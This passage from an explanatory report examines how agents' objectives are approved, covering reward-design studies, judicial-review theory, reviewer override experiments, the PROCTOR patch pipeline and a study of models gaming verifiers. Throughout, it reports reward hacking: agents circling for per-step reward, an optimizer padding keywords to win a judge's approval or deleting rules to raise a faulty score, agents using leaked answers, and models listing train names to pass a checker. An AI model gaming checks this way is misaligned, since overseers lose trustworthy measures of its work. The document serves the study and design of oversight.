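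A sound measure can still rank rewards wrongly if the agent has barely begun to learn. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats each generated reward as a hypothesis and separates writing rewards from the decision to use one. The method pauses training, copies the half-trained robot once for each candidate reward, trains each copy briefly on its candidate, and scores all the copies on the same task measure. Because the copies start out identical, differences in their scores come from the rewards or from chance.

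The method repeats this comparison at several points in training and records which candidate wins, by how much, and whether repeated trials agree. If one candidate wins reliably throughout, the robot trains on that candidate alone. If an early winner later loses reliably to another, the robot switches to the new winner. If the results stay unclear, the method uses a cautious rule and does not switch.

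For a robot arm that had to open a cabinet, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a reward for partial progress. Later ones favoured a reward for the real task. Training briefly on the partial-progress reward and then switching to the real-task reward gave a peak success score of 0.389, compared with 0.215 for using the real-task reward from the start. By the end of training, the scores had fallen to 0.163 and 0.022.

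The comparisons take computing time. When Wu and colleagues used that time for ordinary training instead, the peak score rose to 0.339, but the final score was still only 0.019. Extra training therefore accounts for much of the difference in peaks, but not for the difference in final scores.

People had designed the rewards in that test. With rewards written by language models, the same schedule raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set of candidates but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. It gave no advantage on a ball-balancing task, where every method reached the top score, or on a block-stacking task, where every method failed. The schedule therefore can't be relied on to help in general.

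The support company could still run into the same problem with timing. Suppose it tests "solve difficult billing disputes" on an agent that cannot yet solve any. The objective will look useless, and the company will choose the ticket clock because closing tickets is easy. An approver that can postpone its decision does not have to make that choice.

Picking the best candidate can also leave an agent worse off than picking none. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5 on 13 simulated tasks. For each task, they compared three rewards: the simulator's own, one the model wrote in a single attempt, and one it had revised up to three times after short training trials. Results on three of the tasks, all small grid worlds, show how much the benefit varied.

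| Task | Simulator's own reward | One attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door, reach the goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| Find a way through a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| Cross a gap in a strip of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |

On the lava task, a selector that chooses only from the model's proposals will replace a good objective with a worse one. The fix is to include the current objective among the candidates and keep it unless another is clearly better.

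Wang and colleagues also examined how the rewards failed. One reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. They call this reward flooding. Other rewards had errors about the simulator's interface, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. These errors disappeared from the accepted rewards once the prompt described the interface completely.

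Between rounds, a fixed rule checked for reward hacking. It raised an alarm if the average reward was above 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%, which fits the circling agent well. But a fixed check can do damage when one of its inputs is meaningless for the task. Two of the tasks, in which a simulated body had to run or hop, had no definition of success, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero. Rewards on those tasks reached about 2,000, so the rule raised an alarm in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

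The prompt for the revised rewards in the table also listed common mistakes, which the prompt for the first attempts did not. Wang and colleagues later gave both versions the same instructions and compared them on two tasks with three language models. Revision still had the higher average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Before a company credits its approval loop with an improvement, it should test the proposer with better instructions and no loop.

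### Fixed checks, model advice and human consent

Each of these approvers can make up for some of the others' weaknesses. The support company could first use a fixed check to reject any draft that doesn't measure whether problems get solved. It could then test the remaining drafts and the current objective on simulated customers, and rank them by how few customers return with the same problem. A language-model judge would read the winner and list objections to it. A person would read the draft, the test results and the objections, and decide whether the objective can be used with real customers.

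Every extra stage that can reject a draft will also reject some good ones. Suppose three stages each pass 90% of good objectives and 30% of bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, about 73% (0.9³) of the good objectives and about 3% (0.3³) of the bad ones get through all three. If all three make the same mistakes, 30% of the bad ones get through, and two of the stages add nothing. The loss of good objectives is a reason to let the judge advise rather than veto. A person then has to spend time reading its objections, but those objections alone can't reject a good draft.

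Nobody could carefully review all 400 candidates from a full Eureka search. If the fixed check and the trials come first, the person can study one or two finalists. But the person will then never see a good objective that the earlier stages wrongly removed.

Johnson and Naimi drew on 321 publications to propose a combined design in which agents generate their own goals and pursue them within fixed limits. The design reserves nine kinds of decision for people, including those about legal commitments, privacy and employment, and requires a person to approve goals about security or governance.

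Their experiment tested much less than this. They condensed part of the framework into a procedure of about 5,200 characters and put it before the agents' instructions. The agents worked on 75 healthcare tasks from a benchmark, so they did not choose their main goal. The test left out the human approvals, the rules enforced by code and the goals that persist from one task to the next. Since the agents had to apply the written limits to themselves, the experiment is closer to self-approval than to a combined design.

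The results varied by model and by type of task. When the agent had to request an insurer's consent to a treatment, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10 of 25 tasks with the procedure, up from 6 without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.7-code each went from 3 to 8, while GPT-5.6-sol stayed at 7. When the agent reviewed such requests for the insurer, the procedure cut Gemini's average score by 0.248 on a scale from 0 to 1.

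A long procedure can also reduce performance. The smaller model Qwen3.6 completed 2 of 20 tasks without help, 1 with the full procedure, and 4 with a single added sentence telling it to check that its changes had been saved. For Opus 4.8, a description of what a finished case should contain, based on the policy that applied to that case, worked better than the general procedure and brought the score on insurers' consent to 17 of 25. The samples are small, but the results suggest giving a judge a few conditions specific to the objective it is judging instead of a long general code.

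### Good task scores and bad objectives

Most of these experiments measured the agent's final performance, not whether the approver stopped bad objectives. Ma and colleagues graded the winning reward functions with the same task score that had selected them, so a function that exploited a gap in the score would have counted as a success. Johnson and Naimi had no approver that could refuse a goal, so their results cannot show whether one would have refused bad goals.

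Park and Choi came closest, because they counted both the harmful changes that each approver let through and the improvements it blocked. But each approver made only 18 decisions, all on proposals from the same agent model. The agent was trying to raise signups, and nothing rewarded it for getting a bad change past the approver. A proposer rewarded for approvals might find the approver's weak points much faster.

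Task performance can look good even when an approver rejects nothing. If 95 of 100 proposed objectives are harmless, an approver that accepts all of them is right 95% of the time and the agents will mostly perform well, but it stops none of the five that could hurt customers. To measure that failure, an experimenter has to know which objectives are bad before the approver sees them. These studies did not test their approvers on objectives known to be bad.

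## Deciding what the approver may review

An approver can do harm by vetoing the wrong proposals. The support company wants its approver to reject the objective "minimise the time to close a ticket", but not to reject a sound objective over its wording or replace it with a worse one. The company therefore has to decide how broad the approver's authority should be.

Constitutional lawyers have long argued about the same choice for courts that can strike down laws, and some of that debate applies to AI. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that legal theory and AI alignment share a structure, because both try to shape the decisions powerful actors will make in situations nobody foresaw. Caputo mostly compares AI models with judges interpreting rules. The debate about judicial review is closer to an approver's position, because it concerns when one body may overrule another whose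 job was to decide.

### Hamilton's argument for review

Alexander Hamilton (1788) gave the classic defence of judicial review in *The Federalist 78*. The proposed US Constitution put some things beyond the legislature's power, such as punishing people for something that was legal when they did it. Hamilton argued that these limits would "amount to nothing" unless courts could void any law that broke them.

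Critics replied that this would place judges above the legislature. Hamilton answered that legislators are the people's agents and that the constitution contains the people's instructions to them. A judge who follows the constitution over a statute enforces those instructions against the legislators. The proposer similarly acts for the support company. If the company has ruled that the support agent must never earn reward for closing a ticket before the customer replies, an approver that rejects a draft for breaking that rule is enforcing the company's decision.

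The defence fails if the approver acts on its own preferences. Hamilton described the judiciary as having "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and wanted strict rules and precedents to bind judges and permanent tenure to keep them independent. He dismissed the worry that judges would substitute their own wishes for the constitution's meaning, arguing that they could do the same with any statute. This reply is inadequate because a legislature can correct a misread statute by passing a clearer one, but cannot correct a misread constitution as easily.

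Hamilton also expected review to improve laws before they reached a court, because legislators who foresaw an obstacle would moderate their plans. The task-writing model in Explorer-Zero adapted similarly when it learned to meet its filter's conditions. Such adaptation is useful only if the conditions are the right ones.

### Policing the process

In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), the legal scholar Alexander Bickel named the main objection to judicial review the "counter-majoritarian difficulty". When unelected judges strike down a law, they override elected representatives. Constitutional theorists have tried to solve this problem ever since, but Chemerinsky (2012), in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium*, says the attempt is misguided and cannot succeed.

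Nobody elected the company's language model, so an approver that overrules it does not override voters. But if the company's managers want a new objective and the approver blocks it under a rule they wrote two years ago, the approver is overruling the people the rule was meant to serve. The managers therefore need an orderly way to amend the rule.

One response to Bickel is to let courts protect the political process and leave the choice of values to politicians. Ely (1978), in *Toward a Representation-Reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review*, builds this theory on a footnote in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). The footnote suggested that courts might look more closely at laws that restrict the political processes people could use to get bad laws repealed, and at laws that reflect prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities". Ely argues that this role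 suits the US Constitution, which he reads as overwhelmingly concerned with process and structure. He admits exceptions, including its original protection of slavery.

An approver following Ely would reject an objective that makes failures hard to detect, such as one that rewards the agent for discouraging customers from coming back. The company needs those customers to come back so it can discover that something is wrong. The approver would also check whether an objective raises the average by neglecting a small group, such as customers with the hardest problems. It would not decide whether speed matters more than courtesy.

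Ely's critics doubt that anyone can police a process without making contested value judgements. Michael Dorf traces this criticism from Laurence Tribe to Ronald Dworkin. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) see a possible contradiction between Ely's distrust of judges who look for values and the role he still gives them, and they think later scholars kept the wrong one of the two. The support company would face the same problem, because it would have to decide which groups to protect, and that is a value judgement. People who make fraudulent refund claims, for example, are also a small group that loses from some changes.

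### Waldron's objection and Fallon's reply

Jeremy Waldron defends separate institutions but opposes giving courts the last word on rights. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) argues specifically against strong review, in which courts can refuse to apply a law. Under weak review, they can examine a law but must still apply it. A British court, for example, can declare a statute incompatible with human rights. The statute stays in force, but a minister may then use a fast-track procedure to change it.

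Waldron assumes a society with working democratic institutions and courts, a general commitment to rights, and good-faith disagreement about what those rights require. In such a society, he sees no reason to expect courts to protect rights better than legislatures. He argues that judges get distracted by precedents and the wording of texts. Citizens who lose can also ask why nine judges should decide for them. Legislators can answer that they were chosen in elections where everyone had an equal vote, but judges have no comparable answer, although they too decide by majority vote.

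Only part of this carries over, since a proposer has no claim to an equal say. Waldron's answer to arguments like Hamilton's carries over better. He points out that a bill of rights does not settle people's disagreements, so a judge who applies it to a disputed case is making a choice. If the company tells its approver to reject anything "unfair to customers", it has left the approver to decide whether a long identity check is unfair, and the approver's opinion will look like company policy.

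In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, Fallon (2008) grants for the sake of argument that courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights. He thinks a second veto can still be worthwhile if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Criminal juries work on this principle. Requiring a unanimous verdict and proof beyond reasonable doubt produces more total mistakes than a majority vote would, but it convicts fewer innocent people.

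Suppose that 90 of 100 proposed objectives are good and 10 are bad, and that an approver judges each correctly 80% of the time. It will stop 8 of the bad ones and block 18 of the good ones. The number of mistakes rises from 10 to 20, but only 2 bad objectives take effect. The approver is worth having if a bad objective taking effect does more than 2.25 times as much harm as blocking a good one (18 ÷ 8).

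Fallon's argument rests on two premises that he says he cannot prove: the second body notices some dangers that the first tends to miss, and acting is more likely to violate rights than doing nothing. In the company's case, the second premise holds only if the default objective is reasonably safe. If the agent already works to the ticket clock, rejecting a replacement objective prolongs the harm.

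The argument also doesn't apply where rights conflict. An objective that rewards careful identity checks protects some customers from fraud but locks others out of their accounts. Blocking it helps one group and harms the other, so a veto isn't the cautious choice. In such cases, Fallon would have courts defer to the legislature or decline to review at all. Hutchinson (2009) goes further and doubts that Waldron or Fallon has a reliable way to tell which decisions about rights are correct. The company can count how many customers return with the same problem, but it has no similar measure of fairness.

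Courts usually review a law after it has affected someone, so they may see consequences that the legislature did not foresee. An approver of a draft objective gets comparable evidence only if the company tests the objective first.

### Three jurisdictions for the support agent's approver

The company could let its approver reject a proposal only on listed grounds, reject it only if it is plainly unreasonable, or judge the whole matter from scratch. The table applies each rule to three objectives. For the first rule, it assumes the only listed ground is that the objective fails to measure whether problems get solved.

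| Proposed objective | Listed grounds | Plainly unreasonable | Judged afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the time to close a ticket | Rejects | Probably approves, because a sensible manager could defend speed | Probably rejects |
| Minimise the share of customers who return with the same problem, and hide the contact form | Approves | Rejects | Rejects |
| Minimise the share of customers who return with the same problem | Approves | Approves | May replace it with an objective that is better or worse |

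An approver that defers to the proposer unless a draft is plainly unreasonable follows a rule that James Bradley Thayer set out for courts in 1893. *The Lost History of Judicial Restraint* (Webb, 2024) summarises the rule as requiring courts to presume that a law is valid and strike it down only if its invalidity is clear beyond a reasonable doubt. Law & Liberty's *Why Thayer is Clearly Mistaken about Judicial Restraint* argues that Thayer misunderstood the early cases he relied on. Whoever is right about the history, deference protects poorly against reward hacking, because the objectives that cause it often sound sensible. Deference works better for matters of taste, such as how formal the agent should be.

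Checking proposals against a list catches the ticket clock every time, but only because the list's author anticipated that problem. An approver who reviews each proposal afresh can catch problems nobody listed, but might also mistakenly reject any good proposal.

### An experiment on when a reviewer may overrule

How much damage those mistakes do depends on the reviewer. Ali (2026) measured this in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* by keeping the reviewer's answers fixed and changing only the rule for when they took effect.

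In each task, one component proposes one of seven options and a language model reviews the proposal. The choice must first meet a fixed requirement and then be the best of the options that meet it. A proposal can therefore be correct, violate the requirement, or be compliant but suboptimal, meaning that it meets the requirement but a better compliant option exists.

Ali used two sets of 96 tasks:

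- In the spatial tasks, seven imaginary people each have an ideal policy, represented by a point, and the seven options are points too. One person has special protection, so the chosen policy must lie within a set distance of that person's ideal. Among the policies that do, the best has the smallest total distance from everyone's ideal, with some people's distances counting for more.
- In the portfolio tasks, the options are bundles of public projects. A bundle must stay within a budget and reach enough members of a protected group. Among those that do, the best has the greatest public benefit.

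Ali tested every task with a proposal in each of the three conditions, which made 288 reviews per model for each set. The reviewers were two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

Under the broad override rule, the reviewer could recommend keeping or replacing the proposal, and the recommendation took effect whenever the software could read it. Under the evidence gate, a replacement took effect only if the reviewer correctly recorded the figures showing that the proposal broke the requirement and that the replacement met it. A program checked the recorded figures against the task's data.

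On the spatial tasks, broad review spoiled 85 of the 96 correct proposals for each model, while the gate left them all unchanged. The gate also gave up few improvements, because Qwen changed a compliant but suboptimal proposal to the best option only twice, and Mistral only six times.

On the portfolio tasks, the reviewers were much better at finding the best option. Broad review still made 57 correct proposals worse with Qwen and 39 with Mistral, but it changed 49 and 84 suboptimal proposals, respectively, to the best option. The gate blocked all those improvements. The table shows how the gate changed the percentage of tasks that ended with the best option, compared with broad review.

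| Tasks and reviewer | Correct proposals | Violations | Compliant but suboptimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

Ali's rule guaranteed that the gate would protect correct proposals and block improvements to compliant proposals. The experiment's contribution is to measure the size of these effects.

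An earlier, simpler version of the spatial tasks helps explain the damage. Only one option met the requirement in that version, so the reviewer did not have to compare acceptable options, and broad review spoiled only 8 of 96 correct proposals with Qwen and 5 with Mistral. Both models were far better at checking a limit than at finding the best option within it. Similarly, Park and Choi's judge made no mistakes on written requirements but several when it had to predict signups.

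### When the evidence gate wins

The overall effect of the gate depends on what the proposer usually submits. Ali calculates it by multiplying each condition's share of proposals by the gate's effect in that condition, and adding the results:

Δ = (π_C × δ_C) + (π_V × δ_V) + (π_U × δ_U)

Here π is a share of the proposals and δ is the gate's effect on them in percentage points. C stands for correct proposals, V for violations, and U for compliant but suboptimal ones. If Δ is positive, the gate leads to the best option more often than broad override does.

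Suppose Qwen reviews portfolios and 60% of the proposals are correct, 10% are violations and 30% are suboptimal. Then

Δ = (0.6 × 59.4) + (0.1 × −2.1) + (0.3 × −51.0) = +20.1 points.

If 20% are correct and 70% are suboptimal, Δ becomes −24.0 points, and broad override is better. With equal shares of all three, the gate is ahead by 2.1 points.

When there are no violations, the gate does better than broad review if more than 51.0 ÷ (59.4 + 51.0), or 46.2%, of proposals are correct. Mistral's threshold is higher, at 68.3%, because it is better at improving suboptimal portfolios. On the spatial tasks, the thresholds are only 2.3% for Qwen and 6.6% for Mistral, because broad review helped so little there.

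Ali also let each model write its own proposals for the spatial tasks. Qwen wrote 8 correct proposals, 14 violations and 74 suboptimal ones. Mistral wrote only 4 correct proposals, 3 violations and 89 suboptimal ones. Most of the suboptimal proposals favoured the protected person as much as possible, although the task only required the policy to be close enough.

With these shares, the formula predicts that the gate will gain 5.8 points with Qwen and lose 2.1 with Mistral. The measured gain was 6.3 points and the measured loss was 2.1, although the loss was small enough to be chance. The predictions and the results come from the same tasks, so the match does not show that the formula would work as well elsewhere. Compared with no review, broad review by Qwen fixed 2 proposals and spoiled 7 of the 8 that were correct.

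The formula treats every result short of the best as equally bad, which Fallon's argument suggests is often wrong. A portfolio that leaves out a protected group may be much worse than a second-best portfolio that includes it. With equal shares of the three conditions, the gate lowered Mistral's rate of finding the best portfolio by 15.6 points but raised its rate of compliance with the requirement by 4.2 points. On those figures, the gate is the better rule if a violation is more than about 4.7 times as bad as a compliant second-best choice.

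### Giving the reviewer the option to keep a proposal

The original review form always required a recommendation, which might have encouraged needless changes. Ali therefore ran a follow-up on 48 of the spatial tasks, again with proposals in all three conditions. The reviewer had to choose explicitly between retaining the proposal, replacing it and escalating the case. Under broad review, only a decision to replace changed anything. Neither model escalated any cases.

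| Result under broad review | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals spoiled | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Violations brought into compliance | 27 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Suboptimal proposals improved to the best option | 0 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Suboptimal proposals turned into violations | 0 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

With the menu, Qwen stopped making correct proposals worse, but it also kept every suboptimal one and left 19 violations uncorrected. Mistral replaced every correct proposal, and three of its replacements broke the requirement. The gate did not change Qwen's results. With Mistral, it preserved all 48 correct proposals and prevented the five new violations, but it also blocked the 30 improvements.

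Telling an approver that it may leave a proposal alone is therefore not a dependable safeguard. Asking for a fuller record did not reliably help either. When Ali required reviewers to write down the total distance for the option they recommended, Qwen reached the best option less often. Mistral reached it more often, but its compliance fell from 99.0% to 94.4%.

Both models were small, and Ali used compressed versions that could run on a personal computer. A stronger reviewer might spoil far fewer correct proposals, which would weaken the case for the gate. The tasks were also synthetic. Each had seven options in a table and a right answer that a program could compute, whereas a company choosing an objective for customer support has open-ended options and no answer key. The spoiling rates are therefore weak evidence of what a current model would do with real objectives. The method for deciding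 whether a reviewer should have broad authority is more likely to carry over.

### Setting the limits for the support agent

To apply the formula, the company could sort a sample of past proposals into good objectives, violations of its rules, and acceptable but mediocre objectives by testing them on simulated customers. It could then run the prospective approver on the sample without letting its decisions take effect, and count how many proposals in each group the approver would improve or spoil. A single accuracy score would not distinguish an approver that spoils good objectives from one that fails to improve mediocre ones.

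If most of the proposals are good, or the approver often spoils them, the company should let it reject only on a short list of grounds that a program can check. The list might include these:

- The objective does not measure whether problems get solved.
- It rewards the agent for closing a ticket before the customer replies.
- It makes it harder for customers to return or complain.
- It produces worse results in simulation for a group of customers that the company has named.

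The list has to be right, because a gate that checks an incomplete duty will, as Ali warns, preserve the wrong objective very reliably.

The company should change one feature of Ali's gate, which let a bad proposal take effect unless the reviewer both proved the violation and supplied a compliant replacement. An approver of objectives should be able to reject a draft by proving only the violation, which leaves the default objective in force. An approver with a better idea can submit it as a new proposal for someone else to review.

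Objections outside the list could go to a person as advice, like a British declaration of incompatibility. Ali suggests, but did not test, a similar division, with narrow authority over violations a program can verify and a separate process for other improvements. The company would have to check whether the person acts on the advice. If the person often ignores sound objections and the same harm keeps recurring, the company should add that harm to the list as a ground for objection.

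## Building an approver from fixed checks

The support company now has a short list of reasons to reject an objective. If it can write each reason as a condition on the draft's wording, code or measured results, ordinary software can check those conditions and serve as a non-learned selector.

### What a program can check

The table lists six kinds of check, each with a rule that the support company might write.

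| Kind of check | Rule | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The reward code runs, returns a number from 0 to 1, and reads only ticket fields that exist | A misspelt field name that makes every reward zero |
| Permissions | The text does not tell the agent to open files, run commands or change customers' accounts | An objective that widens what the agent can do |
| Budget | The draft changes at most two sentences of the current objective | A rewrite too large to compare with the old version |
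| Forbidden terms | The draft does not mention closing time or handling time | The ticket clock |
| Held-out performance | Among 200 simulated customers whom the proposer has never seen, no more return within seven days with the same problem than under the current objective | An objective that suits only the cases used to write it |
| Proof | The code never awards a point for a ticket that closed before the customer replied | Every loophole of that one kind |

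The first four checks read only the draft, so they take a fraction of a second and need no trial of the agent. They are also crude, since the ban on mentioning closing time allows an instruction to "keep conversations short" but rejects a harmless draft that says "ignore closing time".

A proof covers every possible case, not only the ones someone tried. Suppose the reward code reads three yes-or-no facts about a ticket: whether it closed, whether the customer replied first, and whether the customer came back. A program can run the code on all eight combinations. In two of them, the ticket closed without a reply. If the reward is zero in both, that proves the code never rewards closing a ticket without a reply. Longer programs need a formal verifier, which can prove a rule for all inputs without listing them.

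But a proof guarantees only the formal statement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checking, notes that the proof checker Lean cannot confirm that a statement captures the problem people had in mind. It cites an audit that reported 4,833 issues in five benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and others nobody could prove. The support company could make a similar mistake. If its software records an out-of-office message as a reply, the agent can earn points for tickets that no customer has answered, and the proof will still be valid.

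Fixed checks also reject good work. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Most of these wrong rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

### A bad objective that passes all six

Suppose the proposer submits a draft with one line of reward code and one new instruction. The code awards a point when a ticket closes after the customer has replied and the customer does not return with the same problem within seven days. The instruction reads: "Tell customers how long the fix will take, and ask them not to write again before then."

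An agent trained on this objective can raise its score by telling every customer that the fix will take ten days, even though both parts of the objective sound reasonable. Customers whose problems remain unsolved will wait until the tenth day to return, and by then their return no longer counts.

The code runs, and the draft requires no new permissions, stays within the budget and contains no forbidden term. The proof holds because every customer replied before the ticket closed. The held-out test also stops after seven days, so it records fewer returns than before. Testing on unseen customers prevents the proposer from fitting its draft to particular people, but doesn't help when the measure is wrong.

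Anyone who has waited for a repair would probably spot the problem. The company could then count returns for thirty days, but an agent could learn to promise a fix in five weeks, after the count had ended.

### How PROCTOR accepts or rejects a change

Wahi gives a detailed account of fixed checks in use. In his redesigned system, PROCTOR, a change to an agent's instructions goes through these steps:

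1. The orchestrator, a coordinating agent, tests the current instructions on a set of training cases. It is the only component that can run tests, open files or apply a change.
2. The critic, a language model, reads the failed cases and explains what went wrong. It may not suggest new wording.
3. The optimizer, also a language model, turns the explanation into a patch, which is a small set of edits.
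4. The orchestrator runs four mechanical checks on the patch. It may add at most one example and make at most two edits, or five if the critic has called for a restructuring. It may not tell the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services. The patched instructions must still load correctly and ask for output in the same format.
5. The teacher, a language-model judge, reads the patch. It assesses whether the new text is general, well structured and concise, and whether the agent could follow it.
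6. The orchestrator applies the patch, repeats the training cases, and restores the old instructions if the pass rate has fallen.

The acceptance rule can be written with three quantities. M is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the teacher approves and 0 otherwise. R is the share of training cases that the agent passes. The orchestrator applies a patch only if

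M × T = 1

and keeps it only if

R after the patch ≥ R before the patch.

A single failed check makes the product zero, regardless of the teacher's judgment. The second condition keeps a patch even if it leaves the pass rate unchanged, so useless instructions can accumulate.

Running the mechanical checks first also saves money. In one run with 100 cases, the three language models used about 15,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that such models process) to write and review a change, while testing used about 45 million.

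### Retries that teach the proposer what the judge likes

A rejected patch goes back to the optimizer with the reason for rejection, and the optimizer gets up to three attempts. The critic, optimizer and teacher retain nothing between rounds, but within a round the optimizer retains every objection to its drafts. Wahi admits that a patch accepted on the third attempt may be an improvement or may only be more likely to get the teacher's approval.

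His earlier experience gives him reason to worry, because there too an optimizer was responding to a judge, and its padding with favoured keywords raised the judged score from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving defect detection. Such padding could pass all four mechanical checks, because an instruction to begin each explanation with certain terms needs one edit, adds no example, calls no tool and leaves the output format unchanged. Held-out cases would not expose the padding if the same judge graded them, because it would raise those scores too.

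The support company could limit this drift by telling the proposer only that the judge rejected a proposal, because the judge's objections reveal its preferences. The company could still say exactly which mechanical check a proposal failed, which does little harm if meeting that check is what the company wants. Without the judge's objections, the proposer would need more attempts, although Park and Choi's agent did nearly as well when it learned only whether a change had been accepted.

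### Held-out cases and cases that no honest agent can pass

PROCTOR splits its test cases into training and held-out sets once, before any rewriting starts. The language models that write and review patches receive only the training cases. The orchestrator reads only the pass rate on the held-out cases, not which ones failed. If the training score rises and the held-out score does not, the orchestrator records a warning that the new instructions may fit only the training cases. The warning does not block the patch.

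These tests need many cases to be informative. In the largest set, with 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones, the training score rose by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement was general. But 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and he reports that repeating an unchanged test often changed the result by as much as one case. His other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case could change the score by 12 to 25 points. PROCTOR uses no held-out cases when a set has fewer than 20 cases in total.

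PROCTOR also plants cases that no honest agent can pass, which Wahi calls canaries. The idea came from a faulty answer key for one of the 47 contract cases, which required the agent to report the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible review would produce that answer, so when agents with access to cached answers scored 47 out of 47, their success on this case showed that they had used the cache. A perfect score on a set with a canary now triggers an audit.

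The support company could add a simulated customer whose problem counts as solved only if the agent quotes a code that appears nowhere in the conversation or the manuals. An agent that quotes the code must have seen the answer key. The test catches the agent no matter how it got the key, unless it fails the case on purpose to avoid suspicion, which Wahi has not seen happen.

A canary can detect leaked answers, but it doesn't detect bad objectives. An agent that tells every customer to wait ten days would fail the impossible case, just as an honest agent would, so the canary wouldn't flag it.

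### What PROCTOR caught

PROCTOR recorded 13 rejections or reversions in about 50 rounds.

| Event | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell, so the orchestrator restored the old instructions | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| The patch replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

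The six patches in the first row had passed every mechanical check, and the teacher had approved them. One of them cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Neither software nor a language model detected the harm by reading the text.

Wahi's own account casts doubt on three of the 13 events he describes as bad changes that did not take effect. The optimizer's instructions allowed three examples per patch, while the mechanical check allowed one. Both rejections for too many examples appear to come from this mismatch, so the patches may have been harmless. He also writes that the placeholder got past the automatic selection and only a human audit caught it.

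A pass rate is also only as reliable as its answer key. In one of Wahi's earlier loops, faulty software had marked a contract that lacked required tax clauses as compliant. The agent lost marks for correctly reporting the omission. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score. An acceptance rule based on pass rates would have kept that change.

Wahi lists three failures that have no mechanical fix. One is a judge that ranks harms wrongly, such as one that failed an agent for overlooking a stray semicolon even though the agent had flagged an illegal three-year contract term. Another is a judge that fails a correct explanation because its wording differs from the reference answer. For judges that are too lenient, Wahi has only a partial remedy, and he has not measured how well it works.

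His paper is a field report that does not compare PROCTOR with the same optimizer running without the checks, so the 13 events cannot show how much difference the checks made. All the language models came from one family, and most scores come from single runs.

### VReAct's comparison of checks and judges

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) tried to measure what fixed checks contribute separately from language-model judges. Their agents answered questions that required linking four facts from a set of 20 paragraphs, so the checks applied to plans and answers, not objectives. All the agents used the same small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

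Each answer went through seven fixed checks, which tested, for example, whether it was empty, whether it named a person when the question asked "who", and whether it only reported a tool error. If an answer failed, the agent could try again a limited number of times and then had to decline.

The agents without checks answered none of their ten questions. Agents with fixed checks but no separate planning step answered eight correctly and declined two. The ten questions were five questions asked twice, and the second round repeated the first exactly, so the result is effectively four out of five.

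Fixed checks rejected 24 outputs and language-model judges rejected three. Afoud and Wu counted a correction when the agent changed its output and the system accepted the new version. By that count, the checks produced eight corrections and the judges one. One in three rejections led to a correction in both cases, so the checks' rejections were no better than the judges'. The checks contributed more because they ran more often and cost nothing.

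The pilot cannot establish that the checks caused the improvement in answers. The agents with checks also had software that stopped them from repeating a search, and the agents without checks tended to repeat a search until they ran out of steps. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this software alone might explain the difference.

Steps that each pass their checks can still lead to a wrong result. For example, one question asked for the son of an Italian navigator who had explored a continent's east coast for England. The agent named the wrong navigator, used that name in the next step, and arrived at James Cook. Each name belonged to a person and appeared in the paragraphs, so every check passed and none located the mistake. The agent never reached a final answer.

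The judges did catch one problem that all seven checks had missed, a placeholder that an agent had submitted instead of an answer. Afoud and Wu then found that three lines of code could catch it. They suggest running a judge while building a system and turning each recurring objection into a fixed check. The support company could do this with its first few dozen drafts, then keep the judge for objections that are hard to turn into code.

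### Models that find the gap

A fixed check is harder to rely on when a model gains by passing it. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models logic puzzles about trains. Some trains went east and others west, and the model had to find the rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tested only whether the model's rule sorted the listed trains correctly.

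Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passed the checker but explained nothing. To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and left everything else unchanged. This renaming breaks a list of old names but not a real rule.

The GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models, which developers had trained with rewards from automatic checkers, gave such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no such training, never did. GPT-5-mini used this shortcut 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. Together, the models used it 40 times in the ten easier levels and 458 times in the ten harder ones. A checker that looks sound on easy problems may therefore fail on hard ones.

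Those models differ in many ways besides their training, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same model, one with the original checker and one with the renaming checker. The gap between the score the model received and the score it deserved kept growing under the original checker but stayed near zero under the renaming checker. The better fixed rule removed the problem, but people had to understand the loophole before they could write that rule.

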